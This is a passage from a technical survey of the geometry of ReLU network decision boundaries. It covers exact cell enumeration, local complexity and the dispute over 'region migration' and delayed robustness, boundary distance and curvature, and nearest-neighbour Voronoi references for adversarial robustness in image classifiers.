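For the small network F, the slice can be the whole plane. The two first-layer walls divide it into the four quadrants, and the last step gives the three pieces of the decision boundary.

The result is exact apart from rounding errors. The computation is feasible because n lines cut a polygon into at most about n²/2 cells, however many inputs the network has. The cells in the slices had four corners on average, which matches, for d = 2, the limit of 2d neighbours that Gaines and Bi proved.

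For an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 neurons, SplineCam found 132,569 cells in 134 seconds. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, it found 1,000 cells in about seven minutes. Three slices through a classifier of Egyptian and tabby cats contained between 60,000 and 120,000 cells each and took 5 to 14 minutes to compute. For the VGG experiments, Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, with simpler ones, so the resulting pictures are exact for the modified networks but not for the standard VGG design.

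### Every cell in a few dimensions

AffineLens, the program by Wei and colleagues, lists the cells inside a box in the full input space, not just those in a slice of it. Like the search by Gaines and Bi, it moves from each cell to its neighbours by solving small optimisation problems, but it works one layer at a time, repeating the search inside each cell for the next layer. It also handles residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and some kinds of pooling.

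The number of inputs limits this approach because the number of cells grows quickly with it. With one layer of 64 neurons, the box contained 742 cells for two inputs, 15,800 for three, 188,312 for four and 2,149,855 for five. The largest of the deeper networks with four inputs had four layers of 32 neurons and 2,294,901 cells. The networks with two inputs had up to ten layers. For convolutional networks that classify photographs or digits, Wei and colleagues went back to two-dimensional pictures, each based on two randomly chosen inputs.

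AffineLens is less useful for studying decision boundaries than for studying cells. Its pictures show the boundary as a white band that Wei and colleagues estimated from the network's outputs. An exact boundary would be easy to add because the program already has the affine map of every cell.

*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) saves work by cutting the edges of cells rather than whole cells. The paper reports that this is more than 20 times as fast as earlier methods, but the method is also limited by exponential growth as the number of inputs rises.

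| Method | What it computes | Largest cases described above |
|---|---|---|
| Piwek and colleagues | every boundary piece and cell | 2 inputs, two layers of 30 neurons |
| SplineCam | cells and boundary in a flat slice | 138 million parameters |
| AffineLens | every cell in a box | 5 inputs with one layer of 64 neurons, 4 inputs with four layers of 32, or 2 inputs with ten layers |

### What a slice can show

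When the boundary is known exactly, people can check it by looking at inputs that lie on it, without reading the network's weights. Humayun and colleagues did this for a clothing classifier and found that images on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both. For a digit classifier, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that this part of the boundary is in the wrong place.

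The clothing result is less informative than it looks. Every image in such a slice is a weighted combination of the three images that define the plane, so a mixture of a top and a pair of trousers will resemble both. The digits are better evidence because a person would classify the image without hesitation, even though it lies close to the network's decision boundary.

Bisection can find one point on the boundary without using cells. It starts with two images that the network classifies differently, tests the image halfway between them, keeps the half of the line in which the class changes, and repeats. After about 50 steps, the point is as precise as ordinary computer arithmetic allows. SplineCam, by contrast, finds every piece of the boundary inside the polygon, including slivers so thin that a grid of test points would miss them.

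This guarantee applies only within the polygon. In the small network, the line x₂ = 2 never meets the boundary and the line x₂ = −1 meets it once, at (1, −1), so neither line shows that the boundary bends. In one slice through the cat classifier, the boundary moved out of the picture between epochs 100 and 150 of training (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the network may still have been distinguishing the two breeds. A mistake that appears in a slice is real, but a slice without mistakes is weak evidence about the rest of the space, because a plane through three photographs leaves out 4,094 of the 4,096 dimensions.

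A slice can also badly distort the angles of the bends. Consider a classifier with three inputs and the output

0.1 · max(x₁, x₂) + 5x₃ − 0.1

In the slice x₃ = 0, its boundary has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). In the full space, the weights change only from (0.1, 0, 5) to (0, 0.1, 5), so the boundary turns by less than 2 degrees. A jagged line in a picture of a large network therefore doesn't show that the boundary itself is jagged. A slice can also make a sharp turn look slight. The boundary of x₁ + ReLU(0.1x₂ + 5x₃) turns by about 79 degrees in the full space but by less than 6 degrees in the same slice.

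Humayun and colleagues give some evidence that one slice may be enough for certain statistics. They computed 20 small, randomly oriented slices around each of five training images. The average cell area varied at least ten times less between slices than individual cell areas varied within a slice. But averages vary less than the individual values they are computed from, so part of this difference is expected. The test also measured the size of cells near an image, not where the boundary runs.

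With very few inputs, most of these problems disappear. Humayun and colleagues also trained a network with three inputs to give the distance from any point in space to the surface of a model rabbit, with opposite signs inside and outside. The output should be zero exactly on the rabbit's surface, so anyone can compare the slices with the known shape, which isn't possible for the boundary between two breeds of cat.

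## Cell density, distance and curvature as measures of the boundary

A slice shows the decision boundary in only two of an image's thousands of dimensions. To compare whole networks, or to follow one network through training, researchers need numerical measures. Some researchers count the cell walls near an input, expecting more of them near the decision boundary. Others measure how far an input must move to reach the boundary and how sharply the boundary curves there.

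### Counting the walls near an input

Local complexity estimates how many walls pass through a small neighbourhood of an input. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, compute it as follows.

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, and step a distance r from the input both ways along each. This gives a frame of 2P points around the input.
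2. Run the network on all 2P points and note the sign of the weighted sum that enters each neuron's ReLU.
3. In each layer, count the neurons whose sign is not the same at every point. Each of these neurons switches somewhere inside the frame, so its wall passes through.

Most of their experiments use 25 directions and a radius of 0.005, and average the count over about 1,000 inputs.

The small network F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 shows how rough the count can be. At the input (1.2, 0.004) with r = 0.005, a frame along the axes includes the point (1.2, −0.001), where the second neuron is off, so the count is 1. If we turn the frame by 45 degrees, its lowest points have x₂ ≈ 0.0005, so the second neuron is on at all four points and the count is 0.

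The same problem is much larger for images. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so 25 random directions are unlikely to include one that points straight at a given wall. If the wall is at a random angle, even the best of the 25 typically reaches only about 8% of r toward it, so the frame detects the wall only if it lies within about 0.0004 of the input. Local complexity is therefore useful for comparing inputs or stages of training, but it does not count every wall near an input.

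Deeper layers add another error because earlier layers stretch and bend the neighbourhood, so a later neuron's wall can pass through it without separating any of the frame's points. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The distortion stayed low for frames with a radius of up to 0.014 and grew almost exponentially with depth for larger ones. The number of walls is also only a proxy for the number of cells.

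The method passed two checks. In a random 50-layer network with no biases, every layer's walls pass through the origin, and a frame centered at the origin detected all of them with only two directions. In a trained digit classifier, the count rose and fell during training with the exact number of cells, computed with SplineCam.

### Walls that gather at the boundary

Humayun and colleagues kept measuring local complexity long after their networks had fitted all the training examples. Their main example is a four-layer ReLU network, 200 neurons wide, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. Local complexity around the training images fell at first, then rose, then fell again after about 10,000 steps.

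In this last phase, the density of cell walls also fell around test images and random points. Exact computations of the cells on planes through three training images showed that, late in training, large cells surrounded the images and the walls were concentrated along the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this shift region migration.

They also counted the cells in four equal-sized squares late in the training of a similar network that started with unusually large weights. The two squares near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 cells, and the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The squares differ less in walls than in cells, because the number of cells in a slice grows roughly with the square of the number of lines that cut it. By that rule, the squares near the boundary had between 1.6 and 2 times as many walls as the others.

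While the walls were moving, the networks also seemed to become robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause a wrong prediction. Humayun and colleagues mainly used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the network's loss while keeping each pixel close to its original value. They called the improvement delayed robustness because it came long after accuracy on ordinary test images had levelled off. It appeared in convolutional networks, including the common image classifier ResNet18, on both CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 began to resist the attack after 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones.

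Humayun and colleagues see this as a form of grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new inputs long after it has fitted its training examples. They think this happens because the network becomes affine over a larger area around each training image, while the cell walls at the boundary let it change sharply from one class to the next. They say they have no theory of why the walls move so late.

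### Stronger attacks

If that explanation were right, the density of walls would show both where a network's decision boundary lies and why the network is robust. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) tested the explanation in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*. They reproduced delayed robustness with help from Humayun and colleagues, then attacked the same networks with stronger methods. These attacks removed most of the robustness in the MNIST networks and practically all of it in ResNet18.

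PGD relies on the gradient of the loss, and very long training can spoil that gradient without moving the decision boundary away from the images. One cause is rounding. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the lead of the correct logit. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero once m passes about 17. The gradient with respect to the correct logit, which PGD would use to lower that logit, is then zero too. At a lead of a little over 100, the exponential also rounds to zero and the whole gradient vanishes. Van den Beemt and colleagues call these errors softmax collapse. Cross-entropy training leads to them because it keeps pushing the logits apart after every training example is classified correctly.

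To get around the problem, they shrank the logits until the largest difference was at most 20, which does not move the boundary, and then ran PGD as before. The attack worked again, so most of the images had been close to the boundary all along.

The other cause is Adam, the optimiser that trained the networks. Adam multiplies the averaged gradient by

γ / (√v + δ)

where γ is the learning rate, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Once a network fits its training data, the gradients become tiny and v shrinks with them. With the default values of 0.001 for γ and 10⁻⁸ for δ, the factor can then grow as large as 100,000, and a very small gradient can cause a large step. A variant called AMSGrad divides by the largest v so far, so the factor cannot grow back.

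Van den Beemt and colleagues applied a remedy for each cause to the MNIST networks. They also counted dead neurons, which output zero for every training image.

| Loss | Training | Delayed robustness to PGD | Local complexity near training images | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Adam | yes | falls late | accumulate |
| Squared error | AMSGrad | no | rises, then levels off | stable |
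| Cross-entropy | 32-bit | yes | falls sharply | rise sharply |
| Cross-entropy | 64-bit | no | stable | stable |

Both networks with delayed robustness also had an unstable training loss, and both remedies stabilised it. Runs with different starting weights and different samples of 1,000 digits gave the same result.

The remedies worked less well on ResNet18. With cross-entropy, 64-bit precision only postponed the apparent robustness, because the logits grow fast enough to exceed even 64-bit precision within a million steps. With squared error, AMSGrad reduced a small, noisy gain in robustness but did not remove it. In all these cases, the stronger attacks removed almost all of the apparent robustness, so it was not real.

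Humayun and colleagues found that delayed robustness does not appear in networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. They suggested that batch normalisation holds the walls close to the training data. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest instead that it stops the logits from growing large enough to cause rounding errors. Both explanations fit the finding, but only the second also accounts for the success of the stronger attacks.

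### What is left of region migration

Some robustness did survive in the MNIST networks whose loss had been unstable. Humayun and colleagues had also reported a rise in robustness to AutoAttack, one of the stronger methods. Van den Beemt and colleagues offer two explanations. Even the stronger attacks may miss some adversarial examples, and formal verification could settle whether they do. Or the instability may have pushed the network into a simpler solution with fewer working neurons, which happens to be more robust. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires walls to gather at the boundary.

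The rebuttal therefore refutes the claim that the arrangement of cells made these networks robust. It does not test where the walls are, because Van den Beemt and colleagues drew no slices and measured local complexity only around training images, test images and random points. The earlier slices still show that walls were denser near the boundary in the networks that Humayun and colleagues trained.

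But the new experiments suggest that region migration is less general than it seemed. With stable training, local complexity around the training images did not fall, so the walls seem to move away from the data because of unstable optimisation, not as a normal stage of learning. Walls could still be denser near the boundary in a network trained with AMSGrad, and slices through such a network would show whether they are.

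Dead neurons could be a simpler explanation for the fall in local complexity. If a neuron is off for every training image, its wall cannot pass between any of them, and it may have no wall within the range of possible images. Some walls may therefore have disappeared from around the data because neurons died, not because the walls moved to the boundary. Local complexity began to fall before the dead neurons accumulated, which complicates this explanation. But a neuron counts as dead only once it is off for every training image, and its wall may have moved away from most of them much earlier. Counting the neurons that are on for only a few images would help test this.

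### A theory of wall density

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Niket Patel and Guido Montúfar define local complexity differently, in a way that makes it easier to prove things about. They shift every bias by a small random amount and measure the average area of the walls between linear regions inside a tiny ball around an input, divided by the ball's volume. When the input is two-dimensional, this is the length of wall per unit of area. Averaging over the data gives the network's local complexity.

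The random shifts turn the position of a wall into a probability. Suppose a neuron with a single input x switches where ax = b, and b is random with density ρ. The wall is at x = b/a, so the density of finding it at x is |a| · ρ(ax). The general formula has the same form:

local complexity ≈ sum over neurons of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x))

Here z(x) is the neuron's weighted sum before the bias, and ρ(z(x)) is large when that sum is close to the value at which the neuron switches. A neuron counts only at inputs where a chain of active neurons connects it to the output. This excludes walls that change nothing because a whole later layer is off. The definition assumes that the slope changes across every remaining wall, which is true for almost all weights. Like a plain count of walls, it does not measure how much the slope changes.

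Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity limits the network's total variation, which they define as the average length of the output's gradient over the data. Leaving out some small terms, the bound is

total variation ≤ constant × C × local complexity

where C is the most by which the later layers can amplify a change in a hidden vector. If there are few walls near the data and C is small, the network must be nearly flat there.

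It is harder to show that a flat network is robust. For a network with a single input, Patel and Montúfar prove that a low enough total variation rules out adversarial examples near an input whose output is far enough from zero, but they have no such theorem for images. The distance from zero matters because rescaling the output layer can make every gradient smaller without moving the boundary. They also point out that small gradients make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples. Van den Beemt and colleagues later found that this weakness of the attack explained delayed robustness.

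The theory also explains only some of the experiments. In an MNIST network whose starting weights were twice the usual size, local complexity and total variation fell together late in training while adversarial accuracy rose. With the usual starting weights, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy rose, but total variation did not always fall. Patel and Montúfar attribute this to growth in C, which makes the bound too loose to be much use for judging how flat the network is, though it still holds.

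They also link wall density to compression. The local rank of a layer is the number of independent directions in which its hidden vector can move when the input changes slightly. Networks with a low local rank must also have low local complexity. In networks trained on artificial Gaussian data, the correlation between the two during training was 0.85 at the second layer, 0.96 at the third and 0.99 at the fourth, although local rank changed in a more complicated way on MNIST. Wall density may therefore be a better measure of how much detail a network discards around its data than of where it draws the boundary.

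### Density on harder tasks

*Expressivity Saturation* reports that, beyond a certain difficulty, networks use fewer cells as their task gets harder. Its main experiment trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels, which they could fit only by memorising. The table gives the exact number of cells in the square that contained the points, averaged over five runs.

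| Training points | Cells before training | Cells after 10,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 |

With 10,000 points, the network lost most of its cells and formed no useful decision boundary. With three inputs, the effect was milder. Networks of the same width had about 12,700 cells before training. After 100 epochs, they had about 12,200 when trained on 10,000 points and about 6,200 when trained on 100,000.

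The number of training steps does not explain the result, even though an epoch with 10,000 points contains about 50 times as many steps as one with 200. The network trained on 10,000 points was already down to 41 cells after about 31,000 steps, while the one trained on 200 points had 1,950 cells after more than 60,000.

The optimiser affects how many cells remain. With 5,000 points, plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 cells and Adam left 452, both below the starting count. Given the findings of van den Beemt and colleagues, it would be worth counting dead neurons here too, since neurons that stop working would reduce the number of cells.

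In the digit networks, wall density near the data fell while the classifier remained accurate, but in these experiments the density fell because the network failed to learn. Density alone is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Why density does not locate the boundary

Cell density can be high far from the decision boundary, because some walls leave the function unchanged. Suppose we add a hundred neurons to F, of the form ReLU(x₁ − 5 − k/1000) for k from 1 to 100, all with output weight zero. Their walls all lie in a strip a tenth of a unit wide. A point in the middle of the strip has about ten walls within 0.005, so its local complexity is higher than that of any point outside the strip. Yet the network's output is "yes" everywhere in the strip, and the nearest decision boundary is four units away.

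A wall between cells can affect the logits without changing the predicted class. If the logit for "cat" is ten higher than the next-highest logit, a small bend at the wall changes its value but not the prediction.

Conversely, a stretch of boundary may have no walls near it. The point (1, −3) lies on the boundary of F, but the nearest wall is one unit away, so a small frame around the point gives a count of zero. An image in a large cell can also be close to the boundary. The point (1.1, −3) is 1.1 units from the nearest wall but only 0.1 from the boundary, which runs through the same cell.

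Cells can still give a guarantee if we combine two distances. Within a cell, the hyperplane on which two logits tie lies at a distance of

(lead of the higher logit) / (length of the difference between their weight vectors)

The network applies the same affine map until the input reaches a wall. The boundary is therefore at least as far away as the nearest wall or the hyperplane where that map equals zero, whichever is closer. With several classes, the calculation uses the nearest of the hyperplanes. At (2, −1), the output of F is 1 and its weights are (1, 0), so the hyperplane is one unit away, as is the nearest wall. The boundary cannot be closer than 1, and since (1, −1) lies on it, the distance is exactly 1 and no attack can find a nearer point. The guarantee never extends beyond the nearest wall, which in a large network is usually very close to an image. This is one reason some researchers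 train networks to have larger linear regions.

In many trained networks, walls may well be denser on average near the boundary. The slices by Humayun and colleagues suggest this, as does the small difference in wall density between classes that Black and colleagues found. But anyone who finds a dense patch still has to check whether the predicted class changes across it.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

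*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measures the boundary without using cells. It compares ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class.

For each image, an optimiser searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. It then searches for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. Every pixel must stay between black and white. Together the directions span a subspace in which the boundary is unusually close to the image. To find where the boundary lies between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace and located the boundary along each by bisection.

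In the small network, the answer at (0, 0) is "no", and the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.71. At right angles to that direction, the boundary is 1.41 away, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the boundary were the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 1, those two directions would run parallel to it and never meet it. The finite second distance therefore shows that the boundary bends around (0, 0).

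By the same reasoning, finding 50 directions at right angles to one another suggests that the boundary surrounds an image on many sides, either because it bends or because several other classes may lie nearby. The optimiser found all 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. The table, calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report, shows how many of the 100 images kept their class when moved a given distance.

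| Distance | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

These distances are very small. A distance of 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half of one of its 255 brightness steps. With ordinary training, moving that far in the direction where the boundary is nearest was enough to change the predicted class of 46 images. A distance of 0.25 was enough for 98 images in the nearest direction and for 89 in the tenth-nearest.

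Distances to the boundary grew more slowly than the number of directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between the directions too. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions around ordinary images. This contradicts older ideas that they are isolated points or sit on a few sharp spikes of the boundary.

The averages leave out many directions, however. Paiton and colleagues recorded a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image, as it was for at least 40% of the sampled directions with ordinary training and 60% with adversarial training. The boundary could easily be farthest away in the missing directions, or absent, as it is on the line from (0, 0) towards (−1, −1) in the small network. On MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

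Each distance is also an upper limit, because a changed image with a new class proves that the boundary is at least that close, but a better search might find a closer point. Weak attacks made the networks that van den Beemt and colleagues tested look more robust than they were, and a weak search would likewise overestimate boundary distances. Paiton and colleagues report that their shortest distances agree with earlier work on attacks, which makes a large error less likely.

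With that reservation, the measurements support the claim that adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther from the images. Local complexity could not support this claim. The kind of training affected this distance much more than the choice between ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70.

The searches also show which class lies across the boundary, which a wall count does not. In ResNet-50, adversarial training made the mix of neighbouring classes more varied for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between closeness and meaning, because the classes nearest to an image need not resemble it. In the larger network, the mix became more varied for only six classes.

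### Curvature and smooth activations

Distance shows how near the boundary is, and curvature shows how quickly it turns away from a flat surface. If D is the difference between two logits, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and v is a direction of length 1 along the boundary, then the curvature in that direction is, apart from its sign,

vᵀHv / ‖∇D‖

For the circle x² + y² = R², this gives a curvature of 1/R, so a smaller circle curves more sharply. The boundary around an image with 3,072 values has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. These measure how the boundary bends in directions at right angles to one another, including the directions in which it bends most and least.

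This formula is uninformative for a ReLU network. D is affine inside a cell, so H and every curvature are zero there. Where the boundary meets a wall and bends, the gradient usually jumps and H does not exist. The boundary of the small network turns by 45 degrees at (1, 0) and again at (0, 1), but its curvature is zero at every other point. Even a boundary shaped like a thousand-sided polygon, which looks like a circle, has zero curvature everywhere except at its corners.

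Some earlier researchers avoided the problem by comparing gradients at two points a small step apart. In a ReLU network, though, the estimated curvature depends on the step size. If a single bend lies between the two points, halving the step doubles the estimate.

Paiton and colleagues instead trained versions of ResNet-50 with a smoother activation function, ELU, which had little effect on accuracy. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number u with e^u − 1. They describe it as twice differentiable, although its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero. The formula still works at almost every point, because a neuron's weighted sum is almost never exactly zero.

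The curvature measurements covered 50 images with ten directions each. At every boundary point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary was more sharply curved near adversarial examples than at points between two ordinary test images. Adversarial training made it flatter in both places, and a smaller test on WideResNet-70 gave similar results.

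The boundary was much more curved within the subspaces where it is closest than within random subspaces, and the effect of adversarial training was also harder to see in the random ones. A randomly oriented slice can therefore make a boundary look much flatter than it is in the directions that matter most for attacks.

For a ReLU network, the corresponding measurements would be the angles of the boundary's bends and the distances between them. A boundary that turns one degree at each of 45 closely spaced walls is almost a smooth curve, while one that turns 45 degrees at a single wall has a corner. Counting nearby walls does not distinguish these cases, because many of them may not bend the boundary at all.

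## Voronoi cells of the training data

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the class of the closest training example, so its decision boundary depends only on the examples, their labels and the distance measure. This boundary exists before training, so it provides a fixed reference for where one might expect a network's predicted class to change. Comparing the network's measured boundary with this reference shows where the two differ.

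### A boundary made of cell faces

In symbols, the Voronoi cell of a training example s is the set of points p with

‖p − s‖ ≤ ‖p − t‖ for every other example t

Each condition keeps p on one side of a bisector, the hyperplane that crosses the segment from s to t at its midpoint and at right angles. Every side of a cell is therefore part of a bisector, as Sastry (2025) explains in *Cellular Learning*.

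A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the same class throughout a cell, so its decision boundary is the union of the faces between cells whose sites have different classes. By contrast, the decision boundary of a ReLU network can cut through the interior of an activation cell.

The reference is limited by the quality of the data and the distance measure. For example, one mislabelled photograph gives its whole cell the wrong class. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends looking at the neighbours behind wrong predictions, since they often give clues to a better distance measure or representation of the inputs.

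### Two boundaries that fit the same data

Suppose the class "minus" has one example, at (−1, 0), and the class "plus" has two, at (3, 0) and (3, 4). With straight-line distance, these points have three bisectors, one for each pair.

| Sites | Bisector | Part that belongs to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) and (3, 0) | x = 1 | below y = 2 |
| (−1, 0) and (3, 4) | x + y = 3 | above y = 2 |
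| (3, 0) and (3, 4) | y = 2 | none, because both sites are plus |

The nearest-neighbour boundary runs up the line x = 1 to the point (1, 2), then bends left along x + y = 3.

Another natural choice is the widest-margin line, the straight line farthest from the examples on both sides. Here it is x = 1, two units from each of the three examples. Small networks can produce either boundary. The output x − 1 gives the straight line, and x − 1 + ReLU(y − 2) gives the bent one.

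Both boundaries classify all three examples correctly, so the examples don't determine which answer is right at (0.5, 3), where the boundaries disagree. The nearest-neighbour answer is plus, because the squared distance from this point is 7.25 to the nearest plus example and 11.25 to the minus example. The widest-margin answer is minus, because the point lies to the left of x = 1.

Dividing every y-coordinate by four, as a change of units might, moves the query to (0.5, 0.75). Its squared distance is now about 6.3 to the nearest plus example and 2.8 to the minus example, so the nearest-neighbour answer changes to minus. The widest-margin line is still x = 1, so the two methods now agree, although only the scale of y has changed.

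### Cells that stretch away from the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study the shape of these cells, assuming that each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Handwritten sevens, for example, vary in slant and thickness, but their 784 pixels do not vary independently. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number of dimensions of the surface.

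Their ideal boundary is the decision axis, the set of points that are equally far from the surfaces of two classes and no closer to any other. Suppose that class plus in the example fills the whole segment from (3, 0) to (3, 4). For y between 0 and 4, the decision axis is then the curve x = 1 − y²/8. The nearest-neighbour boundary from the two end points meets this curve at y = 0 and y = 4 and is half a unit away from it at y = 2. More training points along the segment would bring the nearest-neighbour boundary closer to the curve, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general. The widest-margin line would stay at x = 1 as those points were added.

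When examples lie densely on a surface, their cells are narrow along the surface and long in directions away from it. If the examples lie one unit apart on a straight line in the plane, each cell is a strip one unit wide that extends until it meets the cells of another class. Moving an input off the surface therefore tends to leave it in a cell of the right class.

A network has no such guarantee. To resist every change smaller than ε, it must classify points correctly throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface, but ordinary training only rewards it for classifying points correctly on the surface. The higher the codimension, the more directions lead off the surface into parts of the tube that contain no training data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell see this as a main reason why adversarial examples are so common.

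They tested the idea on two circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The networks became easier to fool as the codimension rose. They also measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column of the table gives the share expected for changes in random directions, which follows from geometry alone.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of a right angle to the circle | Random changes within 10° |
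|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The first two rows are good evidence that attacks push inputs off the surface, but the last two are not, because almost every direction leads off a circle in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

The best boundary also depends on the distance measure. For two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 100 dimensions, the best boundary for straight-line distance stays one unit away from both. If distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, the best boundary comes within a straight-line distance of 0.26 units of the inner sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why a network trained to resist one kind of attack had little resistance to another. Other researchers had attributed that weakness to overfitting.

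A ReLU network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces, so it can only approximate a curved decision axis. Three straight segments are enough to separate the two circles, but a boundary that stays 0.9 units away from both needs at least eight. Each activation cell contains at most one segment, so more robustness can require more cells. For spheres, the minimum number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension. These are lower limits, so they are compatible with the spiral experiments of Piwek and colleagues, in which the more robust networks had fewer boundary pieces.

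### Balls cover little of the tube

Adversarial training usually searches for misleading inputs inside a ball around each training example. In high dimensions, these balls fill very little of the tube, because nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, where each ball has narrowed almost to a point.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the fraction of the tube that the balls cover when the examples lie on a regular grid, spaced so that the balls just cover the surface itself. For a flat two-dimensional surface in d dimensions, the balls cover at most about π/d of the tube, which is 0.4% when d = 784.

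They also compare how many examples each method needs. An input in the tube is at most ε from its own surface, and the nearest training example is at most δ further on. If the ideal boundary is a distance r from both surfaces, the other class is at least 2r − ε away. A nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right whenever

ε + δ < 2r − ε

Balls of radius r reach the input only if ε + δ ≤ r, so the nearest-neighbour rule works with gaps between examples about twice as large. For two parallel, flat k-dimensional surfaces, the balls require at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule, or more than a thousand times as many when k is 20.

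The comparison assumes that a network trained on balls may do anything outside them. Real networks generalise beyond their training inputs, so the gap could be much smaller in practice. In an experiment with two parallel planes, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 examples was perfectly robust, while an adversarially trained network with 6,498 examples was not. But the design favoured the nearest-neighbour classifier. If both planes carry the same grid of examples, as the description implies, its boundary lies exactly halfway between them however few examples there are.

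On handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by up to half of the range from black to white. This overstates its robustness, because changes of this size can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one class, so no classifier can protect more than about 11% of the digits, the share of the most common one. Accuracy stayed high because the attack was designed to fool a neural network. A second attack, designed for the nearest-neighbour rule, did fool it.

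The images from this second attack began to look like the digits that the nearest-neighbour classifier labelled them as. Most people would probably read one of them as an 8, but the adversarially trained network still classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take this as evidence that the nearest-neighbour boundary between digits is closer to the human one, although they show only a few images.

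### Training inside Voronoi cells

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) confines each attack to the Voronoi cell of a training image instead of a norm ball around it. The attack follows the gradient of the loss in small steps and stops when the next step would bring the altered image closer to an example of another class than to the original. To save time, the program checks only the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes.

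It ignores examples of the same class, so the attack can cross faces between cells that share a label. The attack therefore explores a region larger than a Voronoi cell, but apart from the shortcut, it stays on the correct side of the nearest-neighbour boundary. The training in effect pushes the network's boundary towards the nearest-neighbour one. It also removes the need to choose a radius, because the region is small near other classes and large elsewhere.

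For digits, the cell-trained network was compared with a well-known network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on balls of radius 0.3, where 1 is the full range of a pixel. The two networks were about equally robust up to 0.3. At 0.4, the cell-trained network was 76.3% accurate and the Madry network was 2.6% accurate.

Much of this advantage came from training on changes larger than 0.3. Averaged over all attack sizes, accuracy was 0.81 for the cell-trained network and 0.67 for Madry's, but training Madry's on balls with a radius of 0.4 raised its accuracy to 0.76. On CIFAR-10, both networks averaged 0.29, with the cell-trained network less accurate on unaltered photographs but more robust to large changes. All these results come from two gradient-based attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues showed how much such attacks can overstate robustness, so stronger ones might narrow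 the difference.

### Weighing the sides of a cell

The nearest-neighbour rule uses a single example and ignores how the others surround the input. *Voronoi Boundary Classification* (Polianskii and Pokorny, 2019) takes them into account by treating the input as an extra site and examining its cell. Each face of this cell separates the input from one training example and counts towards that example's class. Larger and closer faces add more to a class's score, and the method predicts the class with the highest score.

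Polianskii and Pokorny estimate the scores with random rays because computing the faces directly is infeasible for images. The complexity of a Voronoi diagram of n points in d dimensions can grow like n^(d/2).

1. Choose a random direction m of length 1 from the input t.
2. For each training example s, calculate how far along the ray the bisector between s and t lies: ℓ = ‖s − t‖² / (2m · (s − t)).
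3. Find the smallest positive ℓ. The ray leaves the cell through the face that belongs to this example. If no ℓ is positive, the ray never leaves the cell and adds nothing.
4. Add a vote for the example's class, and repeat with new directions.

With the weighting that they use in the experiments, the formula for a vote simplifies to

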